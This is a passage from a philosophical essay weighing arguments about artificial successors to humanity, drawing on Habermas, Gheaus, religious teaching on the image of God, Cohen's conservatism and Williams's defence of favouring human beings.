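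Gheaus (2016) explains the fault in terms of power. Parents have far more power over their children than children have over them. She argues that this inequality is acceptable only where it is needed to give children what justice requires or to teach them traits that morality requires. Enhancing a child merely to please the parents, or to give her more than justice requires, makes the relationship more unequal than it has to be. An advantage of this account is that it applies whether or not the child minds.

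### A mind whose values a company chose

The company in the example has much more power than any parents Habermas discusses. Parents who choose an embryo's genes act once, and the child then grows up and becomes independent of them. A company that owned the artificial teacher could change her values every month, make a thousand copies of her, sell her or switch her off. By Gheaus's standard, it might be acceptable to make her honest, since morality requires honesty of everyone, but it would not be acceptable to make her devoted to the company, or unable to want another job, so that the company could earn more from her.

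In other respects the artificial teacher might be better off than the mathematician who wants to be a musician. Habermas says his objection would no longer apply if a person could painlessly undo what the designer had done. Nobody can undo the selection of their genes, but an artificial mind might be able to rewrite her own values if the company let her. She would have to use the values the company gave her to decide whether to do so, but a woman reconsidering her upbringing also has to use a mind that her upbringing formed. If the artificial teacher were clever enough, she could also design enhancements for the people who had designed her.

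The teacher's contentment may be a bigger problem. The mathematician's wishes conflict with his parents' plan, but the company chose the teacher's wishes, so it could ensure that she never wanted to do anything but teach. If anyone asked, she would say truthfully that she loved her work. There would be no conflict, but only because the company had designed her to be unable to disagree with it. Habermas insists that people must keep the ability to refuse others' plans for them, and she might lack that ability without noticing.

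Habermas briefly discusses someone whose whole biological identity is designed, like the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. Such a person could not complain that the design had interfered with her, because there would be nothing of her apart from the design. Habermas thinks other people could object on her behalf. But they would face the non-identity problem, because it is hard to say how the design harmed her if she would not have existed without it. Gheaus's approach is less vulnerable to this problem, because we can object that a relationship is unfairly one-sided without showing that the weaker party would have been better off if it had never begun.

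None of these arguments gives us a reason to value the teacher less once she exists. If a fire threatened her and a human teacher, the fact that a company had planned her would not be a reason to save the human first. Sandel criticises parents who design children, not the children. Habermas does not deny that designed people have full moral status. O'Donovan comes closest to treating origin as decisive, but he also believes that God made all of us. The teacher could agree that the company should never have made her, or that it has far too much power over her, without thinking less of herself.

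The most convincing complaint about designed minds concerns their relation to their makers, and that relation need not last. In a peaceful succession the human makers eventually die out, and if they have freed the minds they leave behind, those minds are no longer at anyone's disposal. Two of them might then produce a third by mixing their traits at random. It would resemble its parents, but they would not have planned it, and it would meet them as an equal. This looks much like begetting, except that there is no body or birth. An opponent of succession could reply that the first generation's origin counts against all its descendants, but few people would say this about the great-grandchildren of a designed human being.

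The remaining objection is to how the succession would start. It could be serious, since a company that made millions of minds to serve it would be doing a great wrong. But makers who left their first successors free to refuse and to change themselves would avoid much of that wrong, and the argument would then give them little reason to have human children instead.

### Training a mind without specifying it

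In the example, the company got exactly the teacher it ordered, but nobody can yet specify an AI system that precisely. To build a language model, engineers typically start with a network of billions of numbers set more or less at random. A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network becomes good at predicting text, much of it written by people. Further training rewards the behaviour the company wants, such as honest and helpful answers. The engineers choose the training material and the rewards, but not the individual numbers, and they can't simply read the numbers to find out what the system will do. They have to test it, and the results sometimes surprise them.

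This means that even a company bent on mastery gets something unbidden. But it is unlikely to respond as Sandel would wish. When a system behaves in ways the company doesn't want, the company usually retrains it. The beetle collector's father would be doing much the same if he could keep sending his son back to be remade until the boy became a footballer.

Training also doesn't fit neatly on either side of Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made. Following Jonas, he observes that a producer working on dead matter is the only one who acts, while someone who alters an organism intervenes in something already active. Training a network is a little like breeding animals, because the trainer sets the conditions and selects among results she couldn't have produced by hand. But cattle grow just as children do and farmers still slaughter them, so we can infer little about whether makers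 will treat a mind as an equal from whether it grew or was built.

A better test, drawn from Habermas's account of upbringing, is whether the learner can challenge what they are taught. A child told not to lie can ask her parents why they lied to her aunt about liking the curtains. In AI training, a reward changes the network whether or not the system accepts any reason for the change, though training may resemble upbringing in its use of human language and examples of good behaviour. A company could make training more like an education by explaining its reasons to the system and taking its objections seriously, but the training method doesn't require this.

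Training an AI most resembles begetting a child in that the network acquires much of its character from human writing. O'Donovan says parents determine what their child will be only by being it themselves, and people similarly shape the network through the jokes, condolences and grudges they put into letters and novels with no thought of training a machine. To that extent the system takes after us, whatever the company decided, which should make it seem less like a mere product. It is also awkward for Shiller, who hoped that designers could leave our vices out. A company that closely controls its successors' values is making minds to order, but if it lets them take after us, they are likely to inherit some of our vanity and cruelty.

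## Religious grounds for the special worth of human beings

In the first chapter of Genesis, God says "Let us make humankind in our image" and creates people, male and female. Jews and Christians have long taken this to explain why a human life matters more than any talent the person has, and Muslims have a related teaching about Adam. Believers think the doctrine also provides a metaphysical basis for the duty to keep humanity in existence. Secular bioconservatives have had trouble finding such a basis. Jonas said that the duty could have no other kind, and he admitted that he didn't have one.

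Whether the doctrine counts against artificial successors depends on what the image of God is, and Genesis doesn't explain it. Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, sorts most of the theologians' answers into three groups. Some think the image is a capacity, usually reason. Some think it is the task of governing the earth on God's behalf. Others think it is a relationship with God and with other people. Herzfeld, a computer scientist, points out that AI researchers who want to make something in *our* image have had to choose among the same three.

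### Three readings of the image

Most Christian writers before the Reformation connected the image of God with the mind. They had learned from Greek philosophy that reason was the most godlike thing about people and set them apart from other animals. Augustine, the most influential of the Latin church fathers, wrote that reason makes people superior to the animals and that they are in God's image because of it.

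Defining the image of God as reason worked well when humans were compared only with animals. But as Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* notes, engineers have now programmed machines to recognise faces, summarise texts and play chess, which people used to regard as signs of human reason. If the image is reason, an artificial mind that reasoned as well as we do would have it, and one that reasoned better might have more of it. A newborn baby would have very little, which is the problem Kass faced when he based dignity on the higher human powers.

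Thomas Aquinas distinguished step-by-step reasoning from the intellect's direct grasp that something is true. A defender might say that reason includes both, and that perhaps machines can do only the first. But a value-sharing successor is conscious by definition, and it's hard to see why such a mind could never directly grasp that a proof was right.

The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad defended the second reading. Ancient kings set up statues of themselves in provinces they did not visit, to show who ruled there. Von Rad thought God had similarly put human beings on earth as his representatives, and that the whole person, not just the mind, is therefore the image of God.

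A machine could do much of a representative's work, such as protecting a forest or setting fishing limits for a lake, and it might do so more wisely than we have. But a representative must also be appointed. Suppose a king sends a governor to a distant province, and the governor hires a secretary who turns out to be better at governing. The governor may be wise to follow her advice, but he can't make her governor by leaving, because only the king can appoint one. On this reading, humans who died out to make room for better stewards would be abandoning the role God gave them, unless God had told them to hand it over.

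Karl Barth, a Swiss Protestant theologian, gave the best-known version of the third reading. He held that the image consists in being a counterpart to God, not "in anything that man is or does." He took the "us" in "Let us make humankind" to refer to the Trinity, the Christian understanding of God as three persons in one, so that there was relationship within God before there were any people. For Barth, the image is the relationship itself, not the capacity to have one, so a believer can say that God's relationship with a woman in a coma continues even though she can't respond.

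Herzfeld compares this reading with the test for machine intelligence that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. No computer had come close to passing when Herzfeld wrote. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Machines can now hold a conversation with us, but for Barth the image of God lies first in our relationship to God, and a judge cannot determine whether God addresses a machine.

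*Beyond Capacity-Based Imago Dei* (Istinatun and al-Haqqi, 2026) reassesses all three readings in response to systems that imitate human thought and conversation, and proposes one based on relationship and purpose. This seems the right direction for a believer, because an engineer can copy a capacity but not the fact that God chose someone. People's history with God would then make them irreplaceable, somewhat as an original painting's history makes it irreplaceable. But the argument depends entirely on what God has done, so if God has also chosen the machines, it gives no reason to rank them below us.

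### What the Vatican thinks AI lacks

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education that Pope Francis approved, draws on all three readings. It treats intelligence as part of the image of God, says that people should use it to care for creation, and holds that their nature directs them towards communion with God and one another. It also says that the body shares in the image, because spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being and the body is not a container for the real person.

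The note lists many things AI lacks. It says that no AI application can feel empathy, because emotions involve the whole person, including the body. It also says that AI cannot be morally responsible, or learn as people do from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Some of these claims concern present machines. For example, the note says only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. The note's remark that AI has no physical body was already too simple. Herzfeld describes two robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cog and Kismet, whose designers gave them bodies so that they could learn newborns' skills, such as hand-eye coordination.

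A footnote makes the stronger claim that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", meaning that it would do what a mind does without being one. If so, nobody could build a successor that shared human values, and there would be no need to choose between such successors and human beings. But the footnote offers little support for the claim beyond rejecting the view that a mind is nothing more than its functions.

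*Antiqua et Nova* has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the limits of machines. It says a person's worth comes from being made in God's image, not from skills or achievements, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. If worth doesn't depend on intelligence, people can't lose it when something more intelligent is built. Shiller could accept this about everyone now alive and still ask why we should create more people when we could create happier machines. To answer him, a believer also needs a reason for humanity to continue.

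The note also warns against idolatry. AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because it can at least seem to speak. People who treat it as a being greater than themselves would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made it and trained it on human work. This is a fair warning to Verdon, who calls effective accelerationism a "meta-religion". It has less force against Shiller, who wants artificial creatures to have good lives and doesn't suggest worshipping them.

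### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the defence of limits

*Antiqua et Nova* defines transhumanism only in a footnote, but Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) gives it a section of the main text. The latter is an encyclical, a letter on Church teaching and one of the most authoritative kinds of document a pope issues. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers.

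Leo XIV calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", but he objects to transhumanism and posthumanism, which he treats as narratives underlying the technology. He discusses both under the heading "What must not be lost", and follows them with a section on the limit, the heart and the grandeur of the human person. He therefore counts human limits, which a transhumanist would want to overcome, among the things to keep.

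He cites *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which defines the two movements more fully. It was written by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing and even death. They still put human beings at the centre, but the commission accuses them of naive and arrogant presumption. Posthumanists, in the strict sense, doubt that there is any human form worth preserving and blur the boundary between people and machines, which the commission calls escapism. Shiller and Faggella share this doubt, but they would replace human beings rather than merge them with machines. The commission rejects that too, holding that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tensions of human life.

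The commission suspects that both movements start from resentment of the human condition, which it distinguishes from the struggle against unjust conditions. It also fears that people without enhancements will come to seem "superfluous", a primitive humanity on its way to extinction, and that procreation will turn into the planning of perfect offspring. In response, it quotes Jonas's imperative about the permanence of genuine human life. The charge of resentment fits Moravec, who complained about his own drives, better than it fits Shiller, who mostly wants his successors to suffer less and could equally be motivated by compassion.

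The Christian defence of limits differs from the secular arguments about vulnerability and death, because Christians do not think death is good for us and hope to rise from it. The International Theological Commission says that people should neither hide their fragility nor resign themselves to every limitation. It says people can respond to being finite by treating the finite world as all there is, escaping into a "fictitious infinity", or trying to come to terms with their limits. It recommends instead that they live with the tension, hoping for a fulfilment that comes as a gift. On this view, limits matter because they leave people needing something they can't make for themselves.

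Christians call that gift grace, and Leo XIV presents it as the authentic "more than human". The pope and the transhumanists therefore agree that people should hope for more than their present condition, but disagree about whether people can achieve it or must receive it. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the Saveriani missionary order's notice of the commission's study, highlights the study's claim that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ has not already taken in.

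Grace also supports a more direct argument against replacement. The Christian promise to a woman dying in hospital is that she herself will live, in her own risen body. If a happier and wiser being took her place, that promise would not be kept. Christians also believe that God became a human being in Jesus, which gives human flesh a connection with God that no silicon mind has, however good its character.

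Human beings can have special worth without being the best creatures in existence. The eighth Psalm, which the commission quotes, puts them a little lower than the angels. Christians have therefore long believed in minds that are cleverer than ours and do not die, but they have not concluded that humans should give way to them. A Christian who reasons this way might agree that Faggella's "worthy successor" was superior to humans in most respects, but wouldn't see why that should make it their successor.

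The last heading in the encyclical's chapter on AI, "Two cities and two loves", alludes to Augustine's *City of God*. Augustine is an awkward source of support for preserving humanity, because he welcomed the thought of human extinction through voluntary abstinence. In his treatise on the good of marriage, he considers the complaint that the human race would die out if everyone gave up sex. He replies that he wishes everyone would, if they did it out of love for God, because the City of God would then fill up faster and the world would end sooner.

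A believer can answer that Augustine's people would give up children for God's sake, whereas Shiller's would do it because they thought other creatures were a better use of land and energy. Augustine also expected those same people to have eternal life. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. Replacement would then be wrong because it judges human beings to be no longer worth the resources, rather than because it leaves the earth without humans. Christians who want to argue that humanity has a duty to continue can appeal instead to God's command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply.

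### Jewish, Islamic and Protestant teaching

Judaism shares the same text in Genesis and has very old discussions of artificial people. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, says that the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira tested the man by speaking to him, some sixteen centuries before Turing proposed conversation as a test for machine intelligence. When the man didn't answer, Rabbi Zeira told him to return to his dust.

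Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether an artificial man, like the one Rava made in the Talmud, could be one of the ten needed for communal prayer, and decided he could not. Ashkenazi reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's man if he could have been counted. Destroying him was not murder because, on one reading of Genesis, the ban on shedding blood protects only those who form inside another human being. Judging by speech and judging by gestation give opposite results for AI, since chatbots already answer far better than Rava's man did but don't come from a womb. Ashkenazi's gestation test clearly distinguishes humans from machines, but it leaves open why gestation should matter so much.

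Jewish thinkers disagree about how to approach such questions. David Zvi Kalman wants Jewish leaders to begin with basic moral attitudes and make a claim in a global conversation. A contributor to Mosaic, a magazine of Jewish ideas, replies that anything authentically Jewish must grow out of halakhah, or Jewish law, which develops slowly through particular borderline cases. Otherwise, the contributor argues, Jews will offer only "generic bromides" and speak merely as Westerners. The contributor also advises Jews to turn their attention away from nightmares of AI taking over the world. Someone following this method might never produce a doctrine about succession, but might decide whether a particular machine could witness a contract or join a prayer group.

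Muslims are more cautious about saying that human beings are like God, since the Qur'an says that nothing is like him. A well-known saying of the Prophet states that God created Adam "in his image", but commentators have disagreed about whose image that means. The Qur'an's own account is closer to von Rad's reading. God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth, a word that can mean either a deputy or a successor. When the angels object that human beings will cause corruption and shed blood, God answers that he knows what they do not.

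The angels' objection is much like Shiller's complaint about our inherited vices, and God overrules it without denying the facts. He then orders the angels to bow to Adam, but Iblis, the devil, refuses because he was made from fire and Adam only from clay. A Muslim could use this story against anyone who thinks a superior mind is entitled to humanity's place. The story counts equally against anyone who makes Iblis's mistake of dismissing a mind because of its material.

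The Qur'an also says that God could remove people and bring a new creation if he wished, so it does not hold that humanity must last forever. A Muslim opponent of succession can say that only God, and not a company, has the authority to replace humanity. Someone might object that if the replacement succeeded, God must have willed it. The usual answer is that God's permitting an act, such as a murder, does not excuse the person who commits it.

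Protestants, who have no pope, differ more among themselves. Herzfeld found that the strongest defenders of reason as the image of God were evangelicals, while most other scholars had moved to tasks or relationships. But the evangelical statement of principles on AI that the Southern Baptists' ethics commission published in 2019 accepts that AI will far surpass many human abilities, and still denies that it will ever have worth equal to that of people, who bear God's image. Its case therefore doesn't depend on machines being bad at reasoning. It also says that God has entrusted the care of creation to humanity alone, so people may not use technology to usurp that role. O'Donovan, an Anglican, relies instead on our common standing before God.

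### Turing and the soul

In the 1950 paper that proposed his test, Turing discusses what he calls the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing replies that this restricts God's power. God could give an elephant a soul if he wanted to, though he would presumably also give it a brain good enough to use the soul, and he could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would no more be usurping God's power to create souls than parents are when they have children, since both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

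This argument is better than its joking tone suggests, and a believer has to grant much of it. An all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine, but it doesn't follow that he has or will. Christians have grounds in scripture and tradition for thinking that every human child has a soul, but no such grounds for thinking that computers do.

A Catholic would also object to the word "mansions", which suggests that the soul moves into a finished body like a tenant. The International Theological Commission describes the soul as what unifies and organises matter into a living body. A computer is not alive, and engineers have already given it its own organisation. To give it a soul of this kind, God would have to turn it into a living thing, which would be closer to a miracle than to an ordinary birth. Believers who don't accept this account of the soul would have to rely on the first answer.

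Neither answer gives a way to recognise a machine with a soul. A careful believer who thought a machine might have one should presumably avoid mistreating it if it acted as if it could suffer. But she would have no reason to let it replace her grandchildren, because God's love for the machine would not be a reason for humans to give way to it. Succession would also be a strange gamble for her, since it would exchange beings she is sure have souls for beings that might have none.

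### Technology as part of creation

Some religious people welcome radical technology. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner described humans as "created co-creators", whom God made to help bring about the future. The Christian Transhumanist Association holds that science and technology follow naturally from our being made in God's image, and that Christ calls people to work against illness and death. The Mormon Transhumanist Association goes further, treating technology as one of God's means for raising people to immortality. This fits the Mormon belief that human beings can become like God.

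The opponents of religious transhumanism accept part of its premise. *Antiqua et Nova* describes scientific work as collaboration with God "in perfecting the visible creation". Religious transhumanists can then ask why immortality should be an exception. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon insults God by removing a tumour. Religious transhumanists can argue that if God heals through surgeons, he could also raise the dead through engineers.

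A Catholic might answer that she hopes for eternal life, which means sharing in God's own life, and that living for a very long time wouldn't give her this. Someone who never died could still be selfish and lonely, and on her view would still be far from God. Many religious transhumanists could agree, since they want technology to serve that hope, not replace it. The two sides would still disagree about how far people may alter themselves, but that dispute doesn't help Shiller much. Hefner's co-creators are supposed to take part in the future they help to make. A religious case for succession would have to show that God wants them to leave that future, and being creative in God's image is no evidence of that.

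### Reasons for people without the faith

An unbeliever may find these arguments irrelevant, because if no God gave humans a role, they can't abandon it. A believer can reply that a reason may be good even if not everyone accepts it. This is true, but it won't persuade unbelievers, and people who don't share a faith have to decide together what to do about AI.

Believers can also look for common ground with nonbelievers. *Antiqua et Nova* treats human rights as a point on which people of different beliefs converge, and Habermas thinks nonbelievers can learn from the doctrine that humans are made in God's image without accepting it. Many atheists agree that a person's worth doesn't depend on their abilities. But these shared views are mostly about how to treat people who exist, and if other beings peacefully succeeded humanity, no one would be mistreated. The distinctively religious reason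 for humanity to continue, that God gave it a place and a task, is the hardest to express in secular terms.

Someone who is unsure whether God exists has more reason to take religious arguments seriously than someone who is sure God doesn't. If we wrongly refuse to replace ourselves, our descendants can reconsider in a century, but nobody can bring us back if we wrongly die out. Even a modest chance that God wants humanity to continue is therefore a reason for delay. It is a weak reason by itself, because God might instead prefer the machines that Turing imagined as mansions for souls, and because waiting would postpone our successors' lives, which might be better than ours.

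Religious belief also affects whether a peaceful succession could happen. The Pew Research Center estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020. Some religious communities believe God wants them to have children, and they tend to have large families. Shiller's gentle replacement requires nearly everyone to stop having biological children. If most people chose artificial children and a few devout communities did not, those communities would make up more of humanity with each generation. Human beings would not die out unless someone forced them to, and Shiller does not defend the use of force.

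## Keeping what exists and favouring our own kind

Bioconservatives usually try to show that human life has something its replacements would lack, such as mortality, an undesigned nature or a place in God's plan. G. A. Cohen and Bernard Williams defended humanity without relying on such a difference. Cohen thought we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could swap it for a better one. Williams thought human beings may favour one another simply as human beings. If either is right, someone could agree with Shiller that artificial successors would be kinder and happier than we are and still want humans to continue.

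### Cohen's bias towards existing things

According to the *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a posthumous collection of Cohen's essays, he wrote his defence of conservatism in response to a proposal that his own college, All Souls, Oxford, accept outside money. In one version he used an invented college instead of All Souls, to avoid mockery for defending an elite institution he belonged to.

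An imaginary college teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, arguing that this would improve the undergraduates' education, which is the college's purpose. An older professor can accept their prediction and still object that teaching only undergraduates is part of the college's identity, that many members want to preserve that identity, and that the college is a valuable thing people have made.

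Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, calls this attitude a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. One of his two grounds for it is particular value, the value an existing valuable thing has as that very thing. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this by imagining that Michelangelo could break up his finished *David* and use the same rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to do it. Cohen would say that this treats *David* as a mere container for beauty.

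Personal value is the value a thing has for someone because of their special relation to it, even if it is good in no other way. A musician may keep the damaged violin she learned to play on, although it sounds terrible. Only she has this kind of reason to protect the violin, whereas everyone has a reason to protect Michelangelo's *David*.

Cohen thinks both kinds of value apply to human beings. He asks whether we should eliminate envy if a genetic change could do it. He would not want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. He thinks we have reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures, and a further reason because "they are us".

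Unlike Fukuyama and Kass, Cohen doesn't have to explain why the traits that evolution happened to give us deserve special respect. He can admit that if we had evolved with some other vice instead of envy, that would have been the nature worth keeping. Critics suspect that his argument is only a bias towards the status quo, but his examples suggest a more selective attitude, since we don't feel this way about things we don't value, such as a broken kettle.

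Other reasons can also outweigh the bias. Pugh and colleagues describe a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a livelier puppy, and they would be wrong to put Jessie down to make room for it. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but they should still be sad. Cohen also says that justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. Because he was a socialist who wanted to remove the effects of bad luck, this is a large exception, and Pugh and colleagues argue that it might commit him to genetic enhancement for people born with fewer talents.

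Cohen did not say how strong the bias is. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to weigh the bias against other truths. Some philosophers would treat it as part of the ordinary weighing of good and bad. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who always wants the best outcome can count historical significance as a source of final value. Destroying *David* could then make the world worse even if *Eve* is more beautiful. This view explains many of Cohen's examples without his bias. It would also make humanity's history one good among others, and sufficiently impressive successors might outweigh it.

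### What a peaceful succession would destroy

Cohen's bias applies to things that already exist, and in Shiller's gentle replacement nobody destroys an existing human being. The descendants the last people might have had never exist, so the bias doesn't apply to them. Pugh and colleagues raise the same difficulty about genetic changes to future people, and say that the argument from particular value can apply to those changes only if humanity itself is an existing thing.

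Cohen's example supplies an answer. If the fellows of a college stopped appointing new ones, the college would end when the last of them died. Something valuable would be gone, even if no fellow had lost anything. Like the college, humanity has a continuous life that outlasts its members, and each generation takes over languages, jokes and quarrels from the one before. So Cohen's argument passes the replacement test if we can value humanity as we value a college. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) favours an "object-affecting" explanation of conservative intuitions over two rivals. Under any explanation of that kind, much depends on whether humanity is an object that succession could affect.

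Preserving humanity in this sense may require changing people. Pugh and colleagues use Cohen's own example against him with the case of Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug to reduce the envy. He gives up part of his nature to save his marriage, which he values far more. Drugs that slowed ageing could likewise preserve people's memory and hearing.

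Automation gives conservatives a further reason to consider enhancement. Suppose a surgeon has spent thirty years training her hands and her judgement, and her hospital buys robots that operate better than she does. Patients benefit, but she loses work that gave her life much of its meaning. If the hospital had instead invested in drugs or implants that made surgeons as good as the robots, patients could have benefited and she could have kept her work. Automation could also weaken self-government. An algorithm may catch more tax cheats than officials do, but citizens who can't understand its decisions can't easily challenge them. If enhancement helped people keep up with machines, it might preserve self-government as well as jobs.

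This argument is uncomfortable for bioconservatives because it uses their attachment to the present as a reason to alter human bodies. Its weakness is that machines keep improving. A surgeon who needed a new implant every year to keep up with them might eventually preserve her job but little else of herself. Chess is a discouraging precedent. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but that the human partner now adds nothing.

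### Williams on the human prejudice

Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* discusses the charge of speciesism, which Page made against Musk. People who make this charge often assume that anyone who favours human beings must think humans matter more in the grand scheme of things. Williams replies that there is no grand scheme, and no cosmic point of view from which we could be important or unimportant. He says human beings matter more to *us*, which he finds unsurprising because we are the ones asking the question.

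Williams's main example is a burning building. If someone tells us that human beings are trapped inside, that alone is enough for us to send as much help as we can, without first asking how intelligent they are. We already treat "It's a human being" as a reason to help, and he thinks it needs no further justification.

A critic will answer that "he's white" is no reason to rescue someone first. Williams thinks favouring human beings differs in structure from racism and sexism. When racists and sexists had to defend themselves, they seldom said only that someone was black or a woman. They made further claims about intelligence or character, which were false and served their own interests. In his view, our concern for human beings doesn't rest on such claims, though he concedes that it could still be a prejudice.

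Williams also argues that his opponents are no better off. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, holds that killing is especially serious when the victim has capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, which make a being a person. Williams asks why these capacities should count when being human does not. He argues that if they count because we care about them, being human should count too, since we also care about that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, his opponents are again assuming that the universe has a point of view.

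As a utilitarian, Singer can say that what finally matters is how well lives go for those who live them. Williams answers that an observer who felt all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that such an observer would feel the world's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no amount of pleasure would console anyone in that much torment. But Singer's view doesn't require anyone to feel all this. A doctor can give equal weight to the pain of fifty patients without feeling it herself. Williams shows that we can't live from an impartial standpoint, but we may still be able to use one to compare two futures, as Shiller does.

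The part of Williams's essay most relevant to AI is about aliens. He says the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves, whereas intelligent visitors could. He imagines visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate. Others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", appealing to loyalty to their species much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

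Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude, after careful and fair-minded study, that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who had renounced every human prejudice might want to resist, but she could not be sure that this wish wasn't itself a prejudice. Williams says the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?" Shiller, who reached a similar conclusion on his own, would side with the aliens.

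Singer answers, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. That would be the correct answer if loyalty had no part in what is right, but he and Williams disagree about whether it does.

In Alexander's more warlike version of the example, scientists discover an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and have their own hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would want us to win. He doubts that "speciesist" is the right word for this, since it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. He thinks the basic right to life, liberty and property is what matters, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't replace us by force. He would also want them to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things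 like art and philosophy.

Rights explain why we may fight the fleet, but they don't cover a succession in which nobody attacks anyone. Suppose a small people's language and customs disappeared over two centuries because its children freely moved to the city and married outsiders. No one's rights were violated, but an old woman who was the last to know the songs could still reasonably wish her people had gone on. Her wish seems closer to what troubles people about a peaceful succession.

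Williams notices that critical people tend to approve of this kind of loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones. Humans might be dominant at first, while they own the machines, and "humans first" would then sound like the slogan of a ruling caste. Later, as a dwindling minority among superior minds, they would sound more like the old woman.

### Savulescu's objections

Julian Savulescu, who calls Williams's essay the most sophisticated defence of favouring humans, thinks it fails. He first objects that a racist could say the same. Racists have usually offered bad reasons, but one could instead treat "he's white" as a basic reason and refuse to add anything. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked and never claimed that they had to work that way.

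That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't refute Savulescu's point. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* adds a plausible explanation of why favouring humans has never seemed to need a defence. Only humans can understand the claim that someone is human, and humans benefit from it. Black people and women could demand a justification from those who excluded them, and eventually did. A conscious AI could also ask why it should count for less, and "because you aren't one of us" would sound no better than it did when Black people and women were excluded.

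Savulescu's second objection is that perhaps we rush to Williams's burning building because we assume it contains persons, whatever their species. If we learned that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious, few people would risk as many firefighters for them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) go further in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. They think that if we could save only a permanently unconscious human in one room or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another, we must save the extraterrestrial.

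They are probably right about that choice, but it shows only that being a person counts for more than being human, not that being human counts for nothing. Grau borrows an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness, but it matters to us that it was a human being. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some people would still send some help to the unconscious humans.

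Savulescu also asks us to imagine discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that we would hardly care, and infers that species can't matter to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't be much bothered, but says that "human" ordinarily means the kind of creature we are and live among, not a chemical or genetic formula, so our silicon neighbours would still be human. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, and Grau thinks she similarly suggests that Williams's concept isn't simply biological.

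This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it creates a serious problem for opponents of AI succession, because anyone who values humanity in Grau's sense has given up the idea that flesh is what matters. If people made of silicon can be human because they went to school with us and came to our weddings, the same might one day be true of artificial minds that nobody mistook for ordinary people.

### Partiality based on a shared history

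Although Savulescu opposes bioconservatism, he, Pugh and Kahane think the best argument for it appeals to partiality, the extra weight we give to those with whom we have a special relationship. Most people think a man may save his brother from drowning instead of two strangers, but they don't think he may save one person instead of two because the one is white and the others are not. A bioconservative who appeals to partiality therefore has to explain why favouring our species is more like favouring a brother than favouring a race.

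Their answer comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's defence of favouring one's own country. Hurka thinks partiality depends on both a shared history and the good it has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but it was an evil one and gives him no reason to favour them. A perfect replica of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he would have no history with the replica. Most citizens of a country never meet, so they share little personal history, but together they may have built something as valuable as a national health service. Hurka thinks this can justify some partiality among them, though less than among friends.

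Humanity can be described in the same way. Humans developed language, reasoning and self-consciousness over a long shared history, and have produced science, art and much happiness. Pugh and colleagues admit that humans have also done much evil but think the good outweighs it. Chimpanzees share our earlier biological history, and dogs have long lived with us, but neither took part in the history in which humans developed these distinctive capacities.

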